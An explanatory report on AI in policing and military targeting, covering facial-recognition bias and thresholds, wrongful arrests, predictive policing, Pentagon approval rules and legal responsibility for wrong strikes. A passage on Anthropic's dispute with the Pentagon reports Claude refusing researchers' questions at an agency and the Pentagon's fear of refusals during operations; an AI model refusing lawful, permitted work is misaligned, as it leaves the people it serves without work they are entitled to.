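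In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in 100 correct matches, but the police lost three-quarters of their leads. Either most of those leads were wrong, or CCTV pictures score so much lower than the test's clear photographs that many correct matches were lost too. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that both false positives and successful matches fell. The council could have measured the balance by checking how many of a few hundred lost leads pointed to the right person.

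The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use now. The Home Office did state that, at the police's setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, it does so only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. This suggests that the current threshold may be in that range.

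The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, heard about the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The Home Office replied that trained officers review every result and that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, which it would trial in 2026. It could also have updated the existing software, since police were running version 5.5, from 2020, when the vendor had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

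### How well officers check the matches

The Home Office's defence depends on human review, which the police inspectorate examined in 2026 by visiting seven forces and the National Crime Agency. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

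A Home Office survey of database users drew 779 responses, from only 13 per cent of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identification, which it does not.

Forces are also supposed to audit 1 per cent of their searches. Nationally, that would be about 3,000 searches a year, enough for a good estimate of how often officers skip the follow-up checks. According to police chiefs' figures, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent an incomplete return or none.

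The inspectors therefore could not establish whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests. Police chiefs' documents showed no reports of wrongful arrests by November 2025, but this is weak evidence because there were so few audits. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites the cases of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a London roofer whose case went to court, though either match may have come from another system. The inspectors also found that forces could not clearly show that face matching had improved their results.

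The ICO's own audits of five forces were more positive. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports 107 recommendations, of which forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. Greater Manchester Police got a "limited" rating for searches after the event because it had no policy on using the national database. The audits covered governance, so a good rating does not rule out wrongful arrests.

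Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watch list, seems to do better. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that the laboratory's 2023 test of the London police's system found no significant differences by race, age or sex at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans. That rate is per face scanned, so if the system had raised only 20 alerts, one in 20 alerts would have been wrong. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the London cameras wrongly flagged, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

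### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American lawsuits describe in more detail how a wrong match gets past the people meant to check it. *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Reason, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had identified at least 15 wrongful arrests from such matches since 2019. This total can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it includes only known cases and nobody has a reliable count of the searches that led to the right person.

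In 2025, police in Jacksonville, Florida, were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car. Their face recognition software returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Such a score measures how similar two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same man. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards put him at work during the sale. Police showed his photograph to the buyer and the buyer's brother in a lineup, and Richardson spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two children. The sheriff's office replied that it was "incorrect to assume" that face recognition had been the deciding factor, but the lineup is the only other investigative step that the magazine Reason could identify.

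A photo lineup adds little evidence after a false facial recognition match. The software has searched a huge set of photographs for someone who looks like the culprit, and police then place that person's photo among photos of people who look like him. The innocent man is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, and an honest witness may well choose him. Police then believe they have two independent pieces of evidence when the second depends on the first, much as the analyst in the warehouse example counted one old label twice.

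A judge who signs an arrest warrant is another reviewer, but sees only what the officer submits. Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that he had told police he was more than 300 miles away at the time of the incident. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, his lawyers allege that the investigator left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application and ignored a description of the suspect as a regular customer.

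Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. The thief had used a false identity card, and police ran its photograph through Clearview AI, a service that searches pictures from the internet. The former police chief of Fargo later admitted that officers had wrongly believed the software had also compared Lipps with the banks' camera footage, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). He added that a person's picture can appear on a false card used by someone else. The software may therefore have matched the card photograph correctly, even though the officers drew the wrong conclusion from the match.

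Lipps alleges in her suit that police in neighbouring West Fargo had reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. If so, the Fargo and West Fargo forces reached different decisions from the same software output, as the crews of the Vincennes and the Sides did about the same airliner. Fargo has acknowledged errors and banned that use of the system.

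Lipps's lawyers also say North Dakota and West Fargo policies already barred officers from relying on a match alone, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy when one of its detectives allegedly relied on a match alone to have Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Osorio was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

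In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects US officials from many lawsuits. A detective who can be sued personally has a stronger reason to follow the policy.

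### Detroit's rules

Detroit adopted stricter facial recognition rules in June 2024 to settle a suit by Robert Williams, whom police had arrested for shoplifting after a false match. The city also agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* describes the terms of a police policy on facial recognition. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup. They may not hold a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. According to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, the examiners who run searches must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable. Officers must be trained in the technology's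 risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.

The lineup rule would have stopped the Jacksonville police from using the buyer's lineup choice against Richardson, since they apparently had no other evidence. The disclosure rule might have prevented the confusion in Fargo over which picture the software had searched. The main difference from the policies in Florence and North Dakota is that a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

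Detroit must also audit every case since February 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary of the court record by Acker and O'Hara (2023). If police find an arrest made without independent evidence, they must notify a prosecutor, Newsday reports. A published total of the audited cases would be valuable because, unlike the ACLU's list, it would include sound arrests.

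### Software that predicts crime

Crime-prediction software tries to predict where crime will happen or who will be involved. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published an audit of Geolitica, formerly PredPol, which marks small areas for police to patrol. They compared 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018 with later crime reports. They excluded predictions for places that officers had patrolled, because a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime.

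Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate under 0.5 per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries. A Plainfield police captain told the reporters that his department had hardly used the software and had dropped it.

A rate this low could still be better than chance. If a town has 700 such areas and one relevant crime per shift, a randomly chosen area has a 0.14 per cent chance of being the right one. Software that was right 0.4 per cent of the time would do nearly three times as well, but officers would still patrol about 250 areas for each crime they might interrupt. Residents of the other 249 would see more police for no benefit. The audit counted a prediction as a failure if the crime went unreported, so the true success rate was probably somewhat higher.

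Chicago's police kept a list of people they predicted would be involved in shootings. A 2016 study by Jessica Saunders and two colleagues at RAND, a research institute, followed 426 people on the 2013 version and found that they were no less likely to be shot than a comparison group, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects. If so, the arrests would have made the list look accurate to anyone who checked it against arrest records. The police replied that they had since replaced that version, and they stopped using the risk scores in 2019.

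### Immigration agents' phones and Palantir's maps

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in 2025. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app searches government databases that hold about 200 million images, according to documents reported by the news site 404 Media. The Department of Homeland Security keeps the new photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

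Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" finding about a person's status, and that agents could disregard a birth certificate. That would be the opposite of the Detroit rule, because the match would override independent evidence. 404 Media reported that in an Oregon case the app gave two different names for the same woman. The Department of Homeland Security has said that the app is lawful and uses a high matching threshold. As the British figures show, a high threshold can remove nearly all false matches, but only if the pictures are good enough and nobody lowers the threshold to get more leads.

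In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps the agency choose whom to deport and track each case. In January 2026, 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map with a confidence score for each address. Some of the addresses reportedly came from the federal health department. Even if the scores were well calibrated, about one in five addresses scored 80 out of 100 would be wrong. Palantir usually responds to criticism of this work by saying that its customers control the data and make the decisions.

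### Costs when the recommendation is right

All the harms described so far come from mistakes. Critics also object to costs that would remain if the software were always right.

The most basic criticism of the social costs of these systems is that finding a few suspects can require watching everyone. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Unnamed sources said officers had used the recordings to find bombing targets in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

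Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The review used Microsoft's business records, and the company said it did not look at the customer's data, so it could not confirm what the recordings contained or whether officers had used them to choose targets. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first story, so the withdrawal of services did not delete them.

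A better algorithm would not reduce this harm, since most of the people whose calls were recorded would never be suspects. It might even increase it, because accurate analysis makes collecting more data worthwhile. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states ensure, among other things, that the systems do not use data gathered by infringing human rights. Excluding such data could also make it harder for an army to avoid civilians, because phone data is one way to find out where they are.

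Police surveillance is less intrusive but also covers mostly innocent people. British police had scanned 13.3 million faces with live cameras by September 2025, according to *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). The custody database includes many people who were never charged, as Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. Inspectors have also found images in the database that police should have deleted.

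The photograph database can put groups that police arrest more often at greater risk of a false match. If one group has twice as many photographs per head as another, its members will face about twice the risk, even if the software treats every face equally. The Cognitec algorithm further disadvantaged Black women. Deleting the photographs of people who were never charged would reduce the disadvantage caused by the database, and a higher match threshold would reduce the one caused by the algorithm.

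Critics also expect a loss of trust. The evidence so far is that the British public supports police face recognition with conditions. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* cites the regulator's own research, in which people wanted the technology to be accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy. The forces' return to a biased setting does not meet those conditions, but opinion surveys cannot show whether people will become less willing to report crimes or act as witnesses.

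The evidence that analysts lose skill is weaker. British inspectors found that less experienced investigators were more likely to request face searches and often understood them less well. This could mean that new officers are learning to use face searches before they learn to investigate, or just that experienced officers stick to older methods. A police college could test this by giving recruits the same case files with and without the software, and repeating the exercise a few years later.

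Dependence on vendors is easier to see. Microsoft could switch off services that an intelligence unit was using, and the Pentagon had to replace Claude in Maven after falling out with Anthropic. The Microsoft case suggests that dependence can also be useful, because a company with its own rules may be the only outside check on a secret unit. But Microsoft acted after journalists published the story, and the unit could move its data to another supplier.

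A strike can be lawful and accurate and still damage the force that carries it out. A 2026 commentary in the defence journal War on the Rocks describes how British targeting staff ask separately whether they could lawfully strike and whether they should. In its example, a commander is a lawful target but is also involved in secret ceasefire talks. Killing him might end the talks and split the coalition, which a system that ranks targets by military value would not take into account. Critics of Israel make a harsher argument. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* quotes Yuval Abraham, who says AI let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing "without losing the legitimacy of a data-driven assault".

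### Whether software is easier to correct than people

Defenders of these systems reply that people are biased too. Witnesses picked the wrong person out of lineups long before face recognition, and the analysts in Kabul in 2021 needed no algorithm to mistake an aid worker for a bomber. Software at least gives the same answer to everyone who asks, and its records allow someone to find a fault and fix it. The commentary in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes using AI as a permanent critic that looks for legal and political objections to each target. Its author argues that existing review cannot cope with 1,000 strikes in a day, or about 86 seconds each. (That figure assumes a single team taking one decision at a time.)

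The British audit supports part of this reply. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory estimated the software's rate of wrong matches for Black women at about 10 per cent, give or take 5 percentage points. A similar estimate would be hard to make for a detective's memory. Raising the threshold reduced the bias nationwide at once, whereas retraining thousands of officers would take years.

In 2024 the police had a measurement of the problem and a fix for it, but they dropped the fix within weeks because it gave them fewer leads. Most forces did not do the audits that would have shown the consequences, and the regulator learned of the problem a year late. Logs can help only when someone is required to read them and has the power to act on the findings. Detroit's settlement meets both conditions because a court can enforce the review of old cases.

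It is still unclear whether software makes fewer mistakes than unaided officers, because none of these audits compared them. Police could compare them by recording, for each arrest, whether a face match, an eyewitness or other evidence first identified the suspect, and whether prosecutors later dropped the case because police had the wrong person. Until police make this comparison, human bias is a good reason to audit people's decisions too, but it cannot justify accepting an algorithm with a known and correctable bias.

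## Studies of testing and approval rules

Armed forces have more formal approval rules than British police have for face matching. But the strictest military rules apply to weapons, which usually do not include programs that nominate targets.

### What the Pentagon's weapons directive covers

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what an operator has selected. Developers must test both kinds under realistic conditions, including in operational tests. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before any unit uses them. Designers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

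The directive covers an image-recognition model built into a missile, but not the same model running in Maven when an officer passes its detections to a pilot. Either use could lead to a strike on the same wrong building. The Maven use is excluded because a person is presumed to still make the choice, a presumption Rosen and Anderson-Samways call flawed.

Lyngaas's May 2026 CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, found that the directive was still in effect and left the meaning of "appropriate" open. When CNN asked for the latest guidance on AI in war, a Pentagon official cited the directive and said a human operator had "always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

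The vague wording makes sense because no single minimum review time would suit both a ship's crew under missile attack, which has seconds to decide, and the planner of a strike on a fixed building, who may have days. But testers cannot fail a system for lacking "appropriate" judgement until someone defines the word with a number, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles use almost the same phrase and do cover decision support, but they set no test. The dispute over definitions continues. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its terms instead of replacing them.

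### Pressure to approve faster

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first and calls for contracts that let the military use AI for any lawful purpose. In June, President Trump directed the military and national-security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth had already cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46 in May 2025. The armed services run most of these tests themselves, so the main loss is independent scrutiny of their results. It is unclear whether the office has since regained any of the posts.

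The newest approval rules cover counter-drone weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement of a memo setting out the rules. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and if they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance in November.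 That guidance is apparently the same memo.

Slow approval can also kill people. The soldiers at Port Shuaiba had asked for a counter-drone system and did not get one, though the obstacle there seems to have been the Army's priorities rather than its approval process. A weapon that shoots down drones is easier to approve quickly than software that picks buildings to strike, because a false positive may destroy a friendly drone, while one in a target list can lead to a strike on a school. The memo's deadlines do not apply to target-nominating software, and the case for extending them to it would be much weaker.

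### A hypothetical targeting program on its way through the rules

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined what the Pentagon's buying rules would require of decision-support software under the Software Acquisition Pathway, the standard route for custom software. In the pathway's planning phase, a program team must write strategies for buying, testing, protecting and supporting the software before full-scale development starts.

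The study used policy scenario analysis, which means inventing a realistic case and following it through the written rules to see where they give clear instructions. The invented program, Targeting AI, combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person, and has to run near the front with poor connections. For comparison, the researchers also invented a flight planner that uses fixed formulas, weather data and aircraft specifications to find fuel-efficient routes. The comparison was meant to separate problems with software buying in general, which would affect both programs, from problems with how the rules handle machine learning, which would affect only Targeting AI.

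Lugo and Davis rated both programs' guidance for each of five episodes, chosen from ten candidates. "Explicit" meant a direct requirement, such as a named role or a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant relevant guidance too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" meant no meaningful guidance. They used about 20 documents, in the versions current in November 2025.

| Episode for Targeting AI | Rating | Main weakness |
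|---|---|---|
| Training data and rights to it | Partial | No minimum standard for the data's origin, labelling quality or versions |
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary guidance that teams may overlook |
| Cybersecurity and tracing of releases | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Support after fielding | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
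| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review that verifies it |

The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner in all five episodes. A planner can check a route against known fuel and weather figures, but the user of Targeting AI has to recognise when a probabilistic recommendation is wrong.

Testing and human oversight got different ratings even though supplementary guidance exists for both. The program team must write a test strategy, where it can apply the advice on testing AI, but nobody has to write an oversight plan. Under the Pentagon's responsible-AI documents, programs should have accountability, limits on use and a way to switch a system off, but the pathway has no fixed point at which an official checks for them. A team could therefore complete every mandatory document without stating who may override the software or how.

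An oversight plan could have specified in advance who may bypass warnings like those at Minab and whether they must record a reason, though it would not have guaranteed that commanders followed the plan.

Lugo and Davis explain that one of them did all the rating because only that person knew defence acquisition well enough, and they report no check by a second rater. Someone else might have rated testing as partial, since the rating depends on guidance outside the core rules. The finding on oversight is more reliable because anyone can confirm that the required document does not exist.

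The analysis covers written rules and an invented program, so it cannot show what real teams do. A team may write an oversight plan without being required to, or fill in a compulsory form without thinking. Auditors could check actual practice by counting how many of 20 real programs name, in their planning files, the person who can override the software. The researchers recommend comparing the rules with real programs and contracts.

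One proposal would create a separate track for AI within the pathway. The track would require an annex on training data, written triggers for monitoring, retraining and rollback, and content on release records and human oversight.

The Pentagon has since changed its software rules through an instruction called Accelerated Mission Software, which took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that software teams must now record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This may narrow the gap in tracing releases, although the rule is aimed mainly at AI that writes code. A person must also review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The duty to check AI output is therefore more specific for programmers than for the officers who will use the software to choose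 targets.

The instruction also directs the department to use the Software Acquisition Pathway and to link operational evaluation to software delivery, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. If more programs use this pathway, the missing oversight check will matter more.

### Britain, NATO and homeland security

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 policy on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons, so it should cover a program that nominates targets. Each of the ministry's main organisations must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

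The government's plan to link sensors and weapons in a "digital targeting web" by 2027 will make the rules harder to apply. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control over Britain's autonomous targeting plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure undermines the first set of rules, because if nobody counts the civilians a strike hurts, the responsible officer cannot tell whether an approved system is working as the tests predicted.

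NATO adopted principles for military AI in 2021, including traceability, reliability and the ability to switch a system off. Principles such as reliability don't specify what error rate should lead a buyer to reject a system. Member states still approve their own systems. The alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed.

No international forum deals specifically with decision support. The mandate of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons covers only those weapons. Blanchard and Bruun see advantages in adding decision support to the group's work, since its members have spent a decade on human control. But the group has mostly avoided discussing particular technologies, and AI's dependence on data is central to decision support. A new forum could start with that dependence, but agreeing on the forum's scope would take years, and its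 rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons.

The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs the immigration agencies, has a rule closer to Detroit's. Officers may not make an arrest, search or seizure based solely on AI output. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a September 2026 revision kept this ban but let the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. The chief AI officer must document the reasons and stay within the law and governmentwide policy. Human oversight is now mandatory only for "high-impact" uses, in which the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. A face match that leads to an arrest should qualify, but an agency might argue that the match was only a lead, as the Jacksonville sheriff's office did in Jalil Richardson's case.

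### The dispute over weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only gives advice needs one too.

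The ICRC argues that decision-support software needs a review if it is built into a weapon platform, which makes it a "means" of warfare, or if it influences how forces use weapons, which makes it a "method". Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want mandatory reviews. According to Blanchard and Bruun, states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

The ICRC's argument is strong because a target list can determine who is attacked as much as a missile's guidance does. But the category of software that "influences how forces use weapons" is broad. It would include Lugo and Davis's flight planner, which influences a bomber's route, though few people would want a legal review of its fuel calculations. A narrower test would be whether the software nominates or ranks targets, or estimates the civilian harm from attacking them. That test would cover Lavender, the Gospel and Maven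 but not the flight planner.

A review would also have to cover how the system will be used. Lawyers who ask only whether a database program is lawful in normal use would probably approve it, but the legal risk comes from combining the program with an unverified record, a lowered threshold or a 20-second check. Reviewers would need the test results, the intended threshold and the procedure for checking recommendations. They could make approval conditional on all three, so that it would lapse if a commander later halved the review time.

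Repeated reviews would take up lawyers' time, especially for software that changes monthly. A state could limit the burden by requiring a new review only when the purpose, the threshold or the review procedure changes, and leaving routine updates to the testers.

### Which fix addresses which failure

Testing the people and the data along with the software addresses stale records and reviewers who approve too readily. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose realistic simulated ranges that include time pressure, and they want the Pentagon to fund more testing now, before a team that Congress created finishes its standard framework. Law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites the destroyer John S. McCain, where a confusing navigation interface led to an accident that killed ten sailors in 2017. Such faults emerge when sailors use the equipment.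 She also describes a test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise them. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one imitated a fir tree. Testers could pay people to try such tricks before an enemy does.

Maven's models did far worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. A rule could limit a model to the terrain, weather and types of target on which testers have tried it, and software could enforce the limit by marking every detection outside those conditions as untested. But almost everywhere is untested on the first day of a new war. The rule would need to include a quick local test, perhaps on a few hundred newly labelled images, or commanders will waive the limit.

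Systems should be retested after every update, because an average score can hide a dangerous change. Suppose an old model mislabels 50 of 1,000 test buildings, including two of the 20 schools among them. An update mislabels only 40 buildings but gets 12 schools wrong. The update should fail despite its lower total. Testers can catch this if they report results for schools and hospitals separately and set a limit for each. The counter-drone memo's "material change" standard would be risky for updates, because a retrained model can behave differently while its purpose and screens stay the same, and somebody has to notice the change before it counts as material.

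Central Command could not say whether AI had helped choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A log of what the system recommended and what people did would settle that in minutes if it also recorded the model version, the source and date of each piece of data, and how long the reviewer looked at the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. These would help investigators only if they match what actually produced the answer, so their memo suggests requiring faithful records. The plain log of versions and dates is easier to get right and should probably come first.

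Systems need monitoring after fielding because conditions change and opponents learn. A monitoring rule needs a trigger, which Lugo and Davis found missing. For example, a team might check 100 randomly chosen detections a month and suspend the model if 16 or more are wrong. If the model's usual error rate is 10 per cent, the team would suspend it needlessly about one month in 25. If the rate has doubled to 20 per cent, the check would have about an 87 per cent chance of catching the increase in the first month. Without a threshold agreed beforehand, a commander who needs targets may put off suspending the model to wait for another month's figures.

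Blanchard and Bruun add a safeguard that engineers cannot supply on their own: a "control architecture" that sets out who may authorise a system's use, under what conditions and with how much automation. They warn against arrangements that minimise friction between recommendation and attack. The fixes above all add friction, and each takes time, during which a target may move. The fixes are therefore hardest to justify for mobile launchers and easiest for fixed buildings such as the school at Minab.

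### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier can restrict how customers use its product even where government rules do not. Anthropic tried to do this with the Pentagon by keeping its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In March 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar its products from defence contracts.

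Anthropic sued over both designations and has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation, which was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public statements on AI.

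On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), and the majority held that the supplier need not be hostile. The judges also excused as harmless the department's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand. They considered the designation a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its advocacy. The dissenting judge read the second law as requiring malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

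Much of the appeals case was about reliability. Steptoe reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. That worry is legitimate, but a handful of incidents does not establish how often a model refuses, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The Pentagon could have measured the refusal rate by giving Claude and its rivals several hundred lawful military requests. The court did not need such evidence, because it asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable.

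Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). It argues that the panel's ruling allows a law meant for hostile foreign actors to be used against any government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation remains in force.

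Crootof sees Anthropic's stand as a contractor warning that its product was not fit for a particular use. She argues that contractors seldom do this because they gain from overstating what their products can do and are largely shielded from liability for defects. She therefore considers suppliers an insufficient check on the military. It is also reasonable to argue that an elected government is accountable for its wars, while a company that can veto lawful operations has power without that accountability. The appeals ruling strengthens the government's position, and other suppliers may now hesitate to write limits into their contracts.

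Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to recommend targets. Claude reportedly flagged targets in Iran for commanders to decide on, a use that was neither fully autonomous nor domestic. A supplier that wanted to restrict decision support would need different terms, such as a minimum review for each recommendation, and a way to check whether officers on a classified network were complying.

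## Legal analysis of who answers for a wrong recommendation

When testing, review and contract terms all fail to stop a wrong strike, lawyers have to work out who answers for it. Suppose an army's software recommends striking a house as a militia leader's base, with a score of 87 out of 100. The leader moved out eight months ago, and a family of five now rents the house. An officer approves the strike after 40 seconds, although a drone was available to watch the house for an hour, and the strike kills the whole family. An instructor had told the officer in training that about 10 per cent of the software's recommendations were wrong, and a colonel had ordered 300 approvals a day.

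### What the state owes

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, works through a similar case. A base's defence system flags a group of villagers fleeing an attack and carrying machetes for protection. Human sentries agree that the group looks hostile, and the commander orders the system to fire. Attribution is simple because the commander is an organ of the state. The state answers for a commander's official acts even when they exceed orders. The same holds for the officer who approved the strike on the house, so neither case requires attributing anything to the software.

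Whether the state breached its obligations is harder to settle. The officer could have checked the house with an hour of drone footage, so the state probably breached the duty of precaution. Pacholska cites the US investigation of the 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as an example of the common view that such a failure also breaches the duty of distinction.

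Suppose instead that no drone was free, the target was about to escape, and a second source had wrongly confirmed the software's recommendation. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake like this is a breach at all. Some argue that the rule against attacking civilians does not mention intention, so a mistaken attack still breaches it. Others argue that "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intention to hit them. Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading. In 2005 a claims commission declined to hold Eritrea responsible for shelling that destroyed Ethiopian civilian property, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had meant to target civilians. A British court used similar language in 2017, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken the same position. This is weak legal support, and states that expect to fight have an interest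 in the lenient reading.

A state could also admit the breach but argue that its mistake excuses it. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, finds few opinions in favour of this defence and little explanation of it. None of these arguments helps a state whose officer skipped an available check.

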